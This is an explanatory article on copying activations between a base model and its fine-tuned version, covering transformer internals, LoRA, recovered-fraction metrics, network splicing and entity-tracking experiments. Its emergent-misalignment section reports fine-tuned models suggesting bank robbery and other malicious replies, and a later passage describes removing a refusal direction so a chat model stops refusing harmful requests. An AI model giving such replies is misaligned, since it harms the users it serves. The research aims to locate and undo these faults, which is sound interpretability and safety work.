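# Patching Activations from a Frozen Model into Its Fine-Tuned Version

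## Transformers, fine-tuning and activation patching

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a task, a style or a set of rules. The base model is the frozen checkpoint from which this training started, and it may already have been trained to follow instructions. The fine-tuned model has the same architecture and vocabulary but different weights. Because the two models' parts correspond, an experimenter can run both on the same text, copy some activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes) from one, and write them over the corresponding activations in the other. The model that supplies the activations is the donor, and the model that receives them and produces the output is the recipient.

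Researchers use this substitution to find where in a network fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour. When the base model supplies the activations, they also use it to undo an unwanted change while the fine-tuned model runs, without retraining it. Most of the evidence comes from open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters that researchers deliberately fine-tuned to show one behaviour. This evidence applies only indirectly to large commercial systems, whose training combines many aims.

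### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Each input token first becomes a vector, its embedding, which then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block (or MLP, for multilayer perceptron). Neither block replaces the vector; each computes something from it and adds the result. As Meng, Bau and colleagues write it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$ is

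$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the feed-forward block.

This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. The paper's worked examples are toy networks with at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks, but transformers of any size have the same additive structure.

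The feed-forward block works on one position at a time, and only attention carries information between positions. Each attention layer has several heads that run in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. A final matrix maps this average back to the width of the residual stream. Textbooks usually describe a layer as joining its heads' results and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is algebraically the same as each head adding its own term. An experimenter can therefore replace one head's output and leave the rest of the layer unchanged, whereas overwriting the residual stream replaces everything the network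 has accumulated at that position so far.

A transformer processes all of a prompt's tokens in parallel, in a phase called prefill. In the decode phase that follows, it generates one token at a time, taking each as its next input. Each new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it, at every layer, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) defines prefill as the computation of these keys and values for the prompt. A token's entry in the cache depends on the token itself and, as *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023) points out, on all the tokens before it, so the same word has different entries at different places in a text.

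A change made during prefill persists into generation through the key-value cache. If an experimenter overwrites the residual stream after layer 10 at one prompt token, that token's cached keys and values for layers 1 to 10 stay the same, but the model computes those for layer 11 and above from the new vector. Every token generated afterwards can attend to both sets of entries.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

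Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the network, so the difference between the old and new models has as many numbers as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Take a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, $B$ with $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, so that an input $x$ now gives

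$$W_0x + BAx$$

up to a constant that scales the second term. The rank $r$ is small. With $d = k = 4096$ and $r = 32$, the original matrix has about 16.8 million entries and the two thin ones together have 262,144, or 1.6% as many. On GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on only two kinds of attention matrix and cut the size of a saved checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

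$B$ starts at zero, so before the first update the LoRA model computes the same function as the base model. Training never changes $W_0$, so leaving out the term $BAx$ recovers the base model. One copy of $W_0$ in memory can therefore serve both donor and recipient, with $BAx$ left out for the donor run and included for the recipient run. Developers sometimes merge $W_0$ and $BA$ into a single matrix to save time, in which case subtracting $BA$ recovers $W_0$, apart from rounding. Full fine-tuning changes the base weights themselves, so the experimenter has to keep a separate copy of the base model.

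### Emergent misalignment

Patching experiments need a fine-tuned model with a clear fault to remove. Many use emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) credit the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code and got malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, produced the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other everyday subjects. When asked for ten ideas for making money quickly, the original GPT-4o began its list with freelance work, while a version trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

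A second language model usually acts as judge and scores the replies. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, follow the common rule of counting a reply as misaligned if the judge rates its alignment below 30 and its coherence at 50 or more. The coherence threshold keeps garbled text from being counted as misaligned. The resulting rates are often low. When they repeated the insecure-code recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming, about 19 of the 400 replies (4.8%) were misaligned, or 6.6% of the coherent replies. At rates this low, a patch tested on a small sample could appear to eliminate the behaviour by chance.

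The training method also affects how often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned replies. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, Drake and Eberstadt found 3.4% misaligned replies after low-rank LoRA on insecure code and 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data, although full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice gave more than 20%. They conclude that LoRA does not approach full fine-tuning as the rank rises in their setting, although Hu and colleagues had expected it to. They studied one model family, based some results on a single training run, and used different learning rates for the two methods, so the size of the gap may differ in other models. The gap is still a reason not to assume that a patch that works on a LoRA model will work on a fully fine-tuned one.

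Researchers still disagree about why narrow training spreads in this way. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many candidate features, and found a feature that they interpret as a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations caused misalignment, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches persona. For six open models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, they measured each test prompt's distance from the training data in the base model's activations. Closer prompts drew more harmful replies after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm across twelve model-dataset pairs. Converting the same training content from advice to code, or the reverse, roughly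 halved the misalignment.

For anyone hoping to repair a model, the dispute is about whether one correction could work for many fine-tuned models. A shared persona would suggest that it could. Li and colleagues found evidence against this when they took a misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from the same base model trained on bad medical advice, which increased misalignment. Copying whole states from the base model partly avoids the problem because it doesn't require a theory of which direction changed. Retraining is an alternative that can require little data. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code by fine-tuning on 200 benign examples.

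### Activation patching with one model and two inputs

Activation patching replaces chosen internal activations in one run of a network with those from another run and measures the change in output. Ordinarily, both runs use the same model on different inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter first saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt. The experimenter then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt, replaces the output of, for example, one feed-forward block with the saved version, and measures how much the scores for "Rome" and "Paris" change. Repeating this for every layer shows where the network processes the landmark's identity.

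The choice of the second input determines what the map shows. The two English prompts share their language, grammar and topic, so only the landmark can explain a difference. If the saved activations had come from "Il Colosseo è dentro", the same procedure would have located where the network represents the language of the prompt. An older technique called ablation, which sets activations to zero, doesn't allow this control because it removes everything they encode at once.

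By convention, the clean input produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted input is a variant that does not. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour in that setting. Corrupted activations can also be copied into the clean run, and if the behaviour then disappears, it depended on the activations that the patch replaced.

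The tests can disagree, and Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why. If a behaviour requires two components, A and B, to both be in their clean state, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone does not bring it back, because B is still corrupted. If either component is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone has no visible effect, because B is still clean. Something close to the second case occurs in real transformers, where backup heads partly compensate for a head that an experimenter has disabled. One study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite put this compensation at about 70%. A patch that fails to remove a behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the component plays no part in it.

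Successful restorations also need careful interpretation, because a late activation already carries the results of earlier clean computation. In the extreme case, the activation is the last layer's vector at the last position, from which a transformer computes its next-token prediction. Copying that vector reproduces the clean prediction exactly but doesn't show where the behaviour arose.

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which statisticians use to separate a treatment's direct effect from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables and studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" 0.14 times the probability of "she"; with "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio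 was 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the text, set chosen neurons to the values they take under "man", and measured how far the ratio moved. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used such swaps to test what a given location encodes. They illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. If one location holds the sum of the first two, then copying its activation from a run on 4, 5 and 6 into a run on 1, 2 and 3 should change the output to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Meng and colleagues added random noise to the embedding of the subject in prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and then restored one clean vector at a time. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the subject's last token, recovered 8.7 of those points.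 These experiments all vary the input to a single network. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, instead kept the input fixed and copied activations from fine-tuned models into their base model, so that the difference between donor and recipient is the effect of fine-tuning. Copying fine-tuned activations into the base model tests whether they suffice for the new behaviour, and copying base activations into the fine-tuned model tests whether that behaviour depends on the activations they replace.

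## How activations are copied from one checkpoint into another

Suppose that the base model is the donor, the fine-tuned model is the recipient, and the patch replaces the residual stream after layer $l$ at position $t$. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Convert the prompt into tokens once and give both models the same sequence.
2. Run the donor and store its residual-stream state after layer $l$ at position $t$.
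3. Run the recipient as far as layer $l$ and overwrite its state at position $t$ with the stored one.
4. Let the recipient's remaining layers compute from the new state, up to the scores for the next token.
5. To patch during generation as well, choose the next token from the recipient's scores, append it to both models' inputs, and repeat steps 2 to 4 at the new position.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to an assignment. In a notation close to that of *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which tests a training method against emergent misalignment, it reads

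$$h_t^{(l)}[\text{recipient}] \;\leftarrow\; h_t^{(l)}[\text{donor}]$$

During generation, the donor processes the reply that the recipient is writing and never chooses a token itself. If each model wrote its own reply, their fortieth tokens would usually differ, and the patch would mix the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of different text. However, sharing the text means that once the recipient has begun a harmful sentence, the donor's states encode the beginning of that sentence too, which the donor might never have produced on its own.

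Giving both models identical tokens is also awkward when the base model has had no chat training. The fine-tuned model normally receives special markers around each turn of the conversation, and these may mean little to the base model. For this reason, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a study of how later training changes a model's judgements, compared the two versions on an identical plain-text prompt, although a chat model rarely receives such a prompt in normal use.

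Copying a model's own activations back into it should leave its scores unchanged, so this is an easy test of the code. Zhou (2026) ran the test in *Same Targets, Different Computation* and got exactly the unpatched scores on every example in the analysis.

### Choosing what to overwrite

The experimenter chooses the layer, the positions, the component, the phase (prompt or reply) and how much of the old state to keep. The choice of positions alone can decide the outcome. Laubrock gave models a German text and asked whether a human or an AI had written it. In two open models, OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, supervised fine-tuning on example dialogues had made the answers worse for summaries of textbook chapters. Laubrock swapped states between the base and fine-tuned versions after layer 16 of 32. Swapping them at the tokens of the text changed almost nothing, but doing so at the question and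 the cue for the answer transferred the full difference between the versions, in both directions.

The component can be the whole residual stream or the output of one feed-forward block, attention head or neuron. Because the stream is a sum, patching one output changes the recipient's state only by the difference between the donor's and the recipient's contributions. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the residual stream, then moving to finer components, and leaving path patching until last. Path patching sends the new activation to only one chosen later component, while all the others still receive the old one. This distinguishes a head that affects the output directly from one that acts only through a later head, which an ordinary patch cannot do.

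Prompt patching changes states only while the model processes the prompt, and decode-time patching changes them at each newly generated token. The model computes the first token of its reply from its state at the last prompt position, so a patch that includes this position can change the reply's first word directly. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026), which exchanges cached keys and values instead of residual-stream states, treats patches with and without the last prompt token as separate conditions. Rates of misalignment and sycophancy differed substantially between the two.

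Finally, the experimenter can replace the state completely or mix the two versions with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$h_t^{(l)}[\text{recipient}] \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,h_t^{(l)}[\text{recipient}] + \alpha\,h_t^{(l)}[\text{donor}]$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ replaces the state completely. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps the state closer to what the recipient's later layers normally receive, but it usually weakens the effect. Because those layers are nonlinear, halving $\alpha$ does not necessarily halve the effect.

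### The recovered fraction

Let $b$ be any measure of behaviour, such as the percentage of misaligned replies. The recovered fraction is the share of the gap between recipient and donor that the patch closes:

$$R = \frac{b_{\text{patched}} - b_{\text{recipient}}}{b_{\text{donor}} - b_{\text{recipient}}}$$

If 20% of the fine-tuned model's replies and none of the base model's are misaligned, and the patch lowers the fine-tuned model's rate to 5%, then $R = (5-20)/(0-20)$, or 75%.

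The same ratio works for internal measures. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied single components' activations from an instruction-tuned model into its base model. They measured how far a later internal state moved towards a direction associated with following instructions, and divided this by the gap between the two models. They calculated the ratio for each input and averaged the results. This is reasonable if the models differ clearly on every input, but where they barely differ, the denominator is close to zero and a few inputs can dominate the average. Dividing the average change by the average gap avoids this problem.

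$R$ can exceed 100% or fall below zero. Laubrock scored the answers with $d'$, which measures how well they separate AI texts from human ones. A score of 0 means chance performance, and a negative score means the ordering is inverted. On the textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. Copying the fine-tuned model's states at the positions after the text into the base model at layer 12 lowered the score to −0.48, so the recovered fraction $R$ was 194%. Another hybrid took its first layer from the fine-tuned model and all the others from the base model. It scored 0.73, higher than either original model, so $R$ was −64%.

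A hybrid can therefore behave unlike either of the models it came from. On a control task, judging whether factual statements were true, Laubrock's hybrids stayed within or close to the range of the models they came from. But the models did well on that task and were close to chance on the textbook summaries, where a small disturbance can change how the texts are ranked. The control therefore doesn't establish whether the overshoot came from fine-tuning or from a judgement that was already easy to disturb.

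$R$ is also unreliable when the behaviour is rare. Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code model gave 19 misaligned replies in 400. If replies are statistically independent, a second sample of 400 from the unpatched model would typically differ from the first by about six misaligned replies. If the base model gives no misaligned replies, a difference of six corresponds to a recovered fraction of about 30%. A patch with no effect would therefore quite often appear to reduce or increase the behaviour by about a third.

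### Patching every position splices two networks

A patch that covers every position, in the prompt and in the reply, has a simple equivalent. Let $H^{(l)}$ be the states of all positions after layer $l$, with $H^{(0)}$ the embeddings, and let $B_k$ and $F_k$ be the functions that layer $k$ computes in the base model and in the fine-tuned model. The donor's states after layer $l$ are

$$H^{(l)} = B_l(\cdots B_2(B_1(H^{(0)}))\cdots)$$

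Layer $l+1$ of the recipient computes its queries, keys and values from the states after layer $l$ and from nothing else. The patch has replaced all of those states. With $L$ layers in total, the recipient's last layer therefore produces

$$H^{(L)} = F_L(\cdots F_{l+1}(B_l(\cdots B_1(H^{(0)})\cdots))\cdots)$$

The recipient's layers 1 to $l$ still run, but no later computation uses their results, so the patched model computes the same function as a network with base layers up to $l$ and fine-tuned layers above. This holds for the whole reply if and only if the patch covers every position, including each new token. The fine-tuned lower layers can influence later tokens through any position left unpatched.

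Researchers had joined parts of networks in this way before, often with a trained adapter between them, and called it model stitching. Laubrock points out that stitching without an adapter is activation patching that copies the full residual stream at all positions. In Apertus, taking only the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model was enough to bring the judgement of textbook summaries back to at least the base model's level.

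The fine-tuned layers above layer $l$ must compute their keys and values from the patched states. Zhou ensured this by recomputing the complete sequence for each hybrid. Software that uses a cache can get the same result if it keeps the base model's keys and values for layers 1 to $l$ and the ones the fine-tuned weights computed from the patched states for the layers above. Giving the upper layers keys and values computed by the base model's upper layers would be a different intervention.

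With LoRA, the experimenter can produce exactly the spliced network without a second model by leaving out the adapter's term $BAx$ in layers 1 to $l$ and keeping it in the layers above. The model runs once per token, as usual, and no activations need to be stored or copied. This shortcut works only for the full patch. Patching selected positions still requires the base model's states at those positions, which means running the lower layers a second time with the adapter off.

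Patching after the last layer at every position discards everything that the fine-tuned layers computed. The model then uses only the recipient's final normalisation and output matrix, which turn the last state into token scores. In *BLOCK-EM*, the adapters cover only the attention and feed-forward matrices, so these final parts are identical in both models and the patch reproduces the base model exactly. In fully fine-tuned models, these parts can differ slightly. Laubrock tested splices that took none or all of the layers from the other checkpoint. In 15 of 16 cases, $d'$ was within 0.05 of the value for the corresponding intact model, and the largest difference was 0.12.

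A last-layer patch therefore recovers almost 100% of any behaviour, for any pair of checkpoints, because it restores the base model. It also removes everything useful that the model learned in fine-tuning. For a repair, a high recovered fraction matters only if the patch is at an early enough layer, or covers few enough positions, that some of the fine-tuning still affects the output.

### A worked example with three layers

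In a toy network with one position and three layers, each layer multiplies its input by a fixed number. The base model's layers multiply by 2, 2 and 2, and the fine-tuned model's by 3, 2 and 3, so fine-tuning changed only layers 1 and 3. An input of 1 gives 8 in the base model and 18 in the fine-tuned model, a gap of 10. The table shows what happens when states from the base model replace those in the fine-tuned model.

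| Patch after layer | Multiplications that determine the output | Output | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 3 × 2 × 3 | 18 | 0% |
| 1 | 2 × 2 × 3 | 12 | 60% |
| 2 | 2 × 2 × 3 | 12 | 60% |
| 3 | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 | 100% |

Patching after layer 1 undoes the change in that layer while the rest of the network stays fine-tuned, and this closes 6 units of the 10-unit gap. It doesn't show that layer 1 accounts for 60% of fine-tuning's effect. Undoing only the change in layer 3 gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, which also closes 60% of the gap. The two shares add up to 120% because the layers multiply, so each change has a larger effect when the other is present.

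The patch after layer 2 also recovers 60%, although fine-tuning never touched layer 2. The state after layer 2 includes the effect of layer 1, so replacing that state undoes the earlier change. Someone who had tested only layer 2 might have concluded that it caused the behaviour. Exchanging weights instead of activations avoids this mistake, because giving only layer 2 the base model's weights leaves the output at 18. Sun and colleagues use this method, moving the weights of single heads and neurons from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Their results indicate that instruction following probably originates in shallow layers. Heads in the middle layers can look important in activation patching, but they mostly collect and route information from the shallow layers.

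The 100% after layer 3 follows from the construction and carries no information about where the change lies.

A sweep over layers is more useful than any single entry because the rise from one layer to the next isolates what the later layer adds. Here the rises are 60, 0 and 40 percentage points, correctly indicating that layer 2 adds nothing. But the sizes of the rises depend on the direction of the patch. Copying fine-tuned states into the base model at layers 1, 2 and 3 raises the output from 8 to 12, 12 and 18 respectively. The recovered fractions are then 40%, 40% and 100%, so layer 3 now seems to contribute more than layer 1.

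The recovered fractions also depend on the scale of measurement. If the experimenter takes logarithms of the outputs, the first table's fractions become 50%, 50% and 100%, because multiplication turns into addition and the two changes count equally. Experimenters make the same choice with real models when they report either a token's probability or its logarithm. Because this toy model is linear, mixing with $\alpha = 0.5$ after layer 2 gives a state of 5, an output of 15 and a recovered fraction of 30%, half of the full patch's 60%.

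Zhou measures how much the effect of the upper layers depends on the state they receive by running all four combinations of base or fine-tuned lower layers with base or fine-tuned upper layers. In the toy model, with the cut after layer 2, replacing the base upper layer with the fine-tuned one raises the output from 8 to 12 when the state comes from the base model, and from 12 to 18 when it comes from the fine-tuned model. The interaction is the difference between these two increases, 6 − 4 = 2. An interaction of zero would mean that replacing the upper layers has the same effect on either state.

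For real models, Zhou looked at the first position where the two checkpoints prefer different next tokens and measured the difference between those tokens' scores (logits). The test used five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, each split into lower and upper layers at about 60% of its depth. The instruction-tuned upper layers shifted the difference by 2.44 on average when they received their own model's state and by 0.76 when they received the base model's, so using the base state removed about two thirds of their effect.

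In OpenMath2, a mathematics fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, the upper layers shifted the difference on mathematical prompts by 3.28 when given the fine-tuned model's own state and by 3.43 when given the base model's. Patching below layer 19 could not remove this kind of change, because the layers above produce it just as well from the base model's states.

A controlled experiment by Zhou suggests that the behaviour alone does not predict which case applies. Pairs of LoRA models learned identical answers in four output formats, but one model of each pair learned to respond to ordinary requests for a format and the other to invented code words. The code-word models had the larger interaction in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 logits on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 on Llama-3.1-8B. The same trained output can thus depend on lower layers to very different degrees, so the right layer for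 a patch has to be found by testing. Zhou measured only single next tokens at points of disagreement, so the figures do not show how a spliced model would behave over a whole reply.

### How a prompt-only patch reaches the reply

When only the prompt is patched, the fine-tuned model still processes every token of the reply with all of its own layers, so the result is not a spliced network. The patch reaches those tokens mainly through the cached keys and values above layer $l$, because those in layers 1 to $l$ are unchanged. In a model with 32 layers, a prompt-only patch after layer 8 can act through 24 layers of attention, and a patch after layer 28 through only four. A patch after layer 32 has no attention layers left to act through, so it can only change the first token of the reply, and only if it includes the last prompt position.

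A patch can also affect later tokens through the generated text. If it changes the first word of an answer from an agreement to a refusal, every later token is generated from that different beginning, even in layers where the cache hasn't changed. A single changed token can therefore make a weak patch look strong.

An early patch has many layers to act through, but the fine-tuned weights in those layers can reintroduce the behaviour from the restored state. A late patch leaves fewer fine-tuned layers that can do this, but it also has fewer ways to influence the reply. In the prompt-only sweep of *BLOCK-EM*, patches at lower layers reduced misalignment more than patches at higher ones. *BLOCK-EM* treats this as weak evidence that the behaviour begins in the lower layers. But the same pattern could appear wherever the behaviour begins, because later patches had fewer ways to influence the reply.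 Decode-time patching partly removes this ambiguity because it changes the states from which the model directly computes its next tokens.

Prompt-only patches of the residual stream also differ from exchanging a whole cache. When Loos and Eberle copy a prompt's cache, the recipient receives keys and values for every layer, computed with the donor's weights. A residual-stream patch at layer $l$ leaves the cache for lower layers unchanged, and above layer $l$ the recipient's own matrices convert the donor's states into keys and values. The two methods can therefore produce different results for the same prompt. How much a model depends on its cache also varies with the learning rate and with whether full fine-tuning is used.

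Some architectures limit late patches further. The experiments in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) include Gemma-4-E4B-it, whose last 18 of 42 layers reuse the keys and values of earlier layers. Counting layers from 0, no later computation uses the states from layer 23 onward at any position except the last, so a prompt-only patch there has no effect at the other positions, whatever behaviour is being studied. In Qwen3.5-4B, one of the models that Loos and Eberle study, 24 of 32 attention layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead of separate keys and values for each token. A prompt patch still affects the reply through that summary, but the summary doesn't store each position's contribution separately.

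### Why two checkpoints can use each other's activations

Copying works only if the recipient's layers can use a vector that another network produced. Two models trained from different random starting weights may encode the same information in different directions of the residual stream, in which case the upper layers of one could not use the output of the other's lower layers. A fine-tuned model starts with the base model's weights, and therefore the same directions, and training usually changes the weights only a little.

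Zhou tested whether the directions still match between the two models. If fine-tuning had rotated the whole space, rotating the base model's states to align with the fine-tuned model's before inserting them should change the result. Zhou fitted the best such rotation on half of the prompts and applied it to the other half. The average interaction was 1.609 logits without the rotation and 1.615 with it, so the models already shared their coordinates, as far as this test could detect.

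Similarity scores alone are weaker evidence. Laubrock compared checkpoints with centred kernel alignment, which equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same arrangement. At the tokens of the text, base and later versions of OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus scored 0.97 to 0.999. Scores were much lower at the position where the answer forms, with medians of 0.65 to 0.85, and they fell to 0.20 to 0.31 in the Gemma 3 models. Even a perfect score would not show that a vector can be moved from one model to the other unchanged, because the measure ignores rotations. Laubrock notes that scores are also inflated when there are many more dimensions than texts.

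Laubrock also found that every spliced version of OLMo 2 and Apertus produced fluent text. Linear classifiers trained to separate human from AI texts using one checkpoint's activations worked nearly as well on the other checkpoint's activations at the text positions. Their performance dropped far more at the answer position, especially in the upper third of the network. Fine-tuning seems to have changed the activations at that position most, which makes it a promising place to patch but also means that the copied activations there differ most from the ones they replace.

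Another way to test whether two models share features is to apply a sparse autoencoder trained on one model to the other's activations and measure its error. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained autoencoders on six base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and applied them to the chat versions at three depths. Moving from ordinary text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added only another 2 to 3%. The transfer fails between the base and chat versions of the original Gemma 2B, whose weights differ more than usual. In other pairs, it fails on the few activations of extreme size, many of them at the token that marks the start of a text.

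A base model's autoencoder can reconstruct a chat model's activations even where the two models' activations differ. Galichin and colleagues ran base and chat models on identical tokens and selected those where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13 to 17% of all tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, the autoencoder's squared error in reconstructing the chat activations was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations. Only 10 to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. The researchers therefore find incomplete the earlier explanation that a dictionary transfers because the two models' activations are nearly the same. They propose that fine-tuning keeps the dictionary but changes when each feature becomes active, which they call feature drift.

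Because they had selected tokens on which the models disagree, they were bound to find some loss of overlap. Their test of refusal in Gemma-2-2B is more convincing. They picked the 64 features that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them to approximate a known direction that controls refusal. Removing the combined direction from the chat model's activations lowered the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. When they picked the 64 features from the base model's activations instead, the share fell only to about 70%. The two sets shared only five features.

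The similarity account and the drift account both predict that a patched model will stay fluent, but they differ on what the patch changes. If the activations are nearly identical, most of the overwriting has no effect and the behaviour must depend on a small number of tokens. If features have drifted, the base state brings in a different set of features that the recipient can still use, which would restore the conditions under which they became active before fine-tuning. The refusal result also implies that patching base states into the wrong positions could remove the features that make a chat model refuse harmful requests, along with the features the patch is meant to remove.

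Copying activations between models can reduce accuracy even when the models share an ancestor. In *DroidSpeak*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to save computation by letting one model reuse another's cache. They tested eight pairs of models, with both models in each pair derived from the same foundation model. Reusing the complete cache for a prompt cut most of the receiving models' accuracy by more than half on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. When the researchers reused one layer's cache at a time, only 11% of layers on average caused a large drop.

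The cache always came from the model that was worse at the task, and the receiving model still did better with this cache than the weaker model did alone. The patch may therefore have worked as intended and lowered accuracy by carrying over the weaker model's performance. An accuracy score cannot distinguish this from damage caused by incompatibility between the models.

### A failed substitution between unlike models

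When the two models do not share their starting weights, the experimenter needs a way to translate between their activations. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tested a learned translation from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M, which have the same architecture and tokenizer but differ in size and in the width of the residual stream. They trained a linear map from the small model's states at layer 8 to the large model's states at layer 16, about two thirds of the way through each network. The map was good by the usual standard, with the translated vectors having an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the large model's own after scaling to equal length.

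They then replaced the large model's states with the translated vectors while it answered 396 multi-step reasoning questions. The correct answer appeared in 8.84% of its replies without a patch, but in only 0.25% with the translated vectors. This was partly because the translated vectors were too short, with an average length of 0.85 compared with 68.70 for the large model's own states. Correcting the length raised the score only to 0.76%. A mixture with $\alpha = 0.30$ reached 4.88%. Adding a very small amount of the translated vector to the existing state gave 9.26%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no patch.

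The controls rule out a fault in the code, because copying the large model's own states back left its score unchanged at 8.84%. Random vectors of the correct length gave 0%, and translated vectors from the wrong questions gave 0.59%, about the same as those from the right ones. The map evidently preserved little question-specific information in a form the large model could use. A cosine of 0.97 still leaves an error perpendicular to the correct vector of almost a quarter of the vector's length.

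The result covers one pair of small models at one depth, on a task the larger model already did poorly. The map was trained to match activations, not to keep the receiving model's answers correct. Other researchers have had more success using learned maps to transfer safety interventions between models, which involves adjusting activations instead of replacing them.

In fine-tuned models, Galichin and colleagues found cosines below 0.9 on more than a tenth of tokens, yet spliced checkpoints such as Laubrock's still write fluent text. The studies used different models and layers, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but closeness alone is unlikely to explain why this substitution works and the one using a learned map fails. A more plausible explanation is that the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version consists largely of features that both networks already use,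 whereas the error of a learned map can point in directions that have no meaning in the recipient network.

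## Copying fine-tuned activations into the base model

Researchers copy activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model to find out what fine-tuning added and where in the network it takes effect. A successful patch also shows that the base model's remaining layers could already use the copied activations.

### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

Prakash and colleagues introduced the method as cross-model activation patching and used it to study entity tracking, the ability to track which object belongs to which name. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F", and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the", so the correct next token is "apple". Guessing among the seven objects would give 0.14 accuracy. The base model, Llama-7B, scored 0.66, and Vicuna-7B, a version fine-tuned on user conversations, scored 0.67. But two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B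 (with LoRA) and FLoat-7B (without LoRA), scored 0.82.

Before patching between models, the researchers looked for the attention heads that perform the task in Llama-7B. They used path patching to find the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, then worked backwards through the network, finding the heads that feed those at each step. They dropped heads that contributed less than 1%, which left 72 in four groups. Five "structure readers" collect information where the text first mentions the box's label. Twenty "position detectors" pick up this information at the label in the question and encode the correct object's position in the list. Seven "position transmitters" carry that position to the last token, where forty "value fetchers" use it to attend to the object and copy it into the output.

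To test this circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average. Llama-7B still had an accuracy of 0.66. The same 72 heads gave 0.73 in Goat and 0.72 in FLoat, or 88 to 89% of those models' full accuracy, while random sets of equal size scored about zero. A separate search in each arithmetic model found a larger circuit of 175 heads that work in the same way. Fine-tuning seems to have kept the mechanism and added heads to it, although only 54 of Llama's 72 heads reappear in the same group of Goat's circuit.

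For the cross-model test, Prakash and colleagues ran a fine-tuned model and Llama-7B on the same prompt, then replaced the outputs of one group of heads in Llama with those from the fine-tuned model. Copying the value fetchers' outputs alone (56 heads from Goat, or 60 from FLoat) raised Llama to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Copying the position transmitters' outputs also raised its accuracy substantially.

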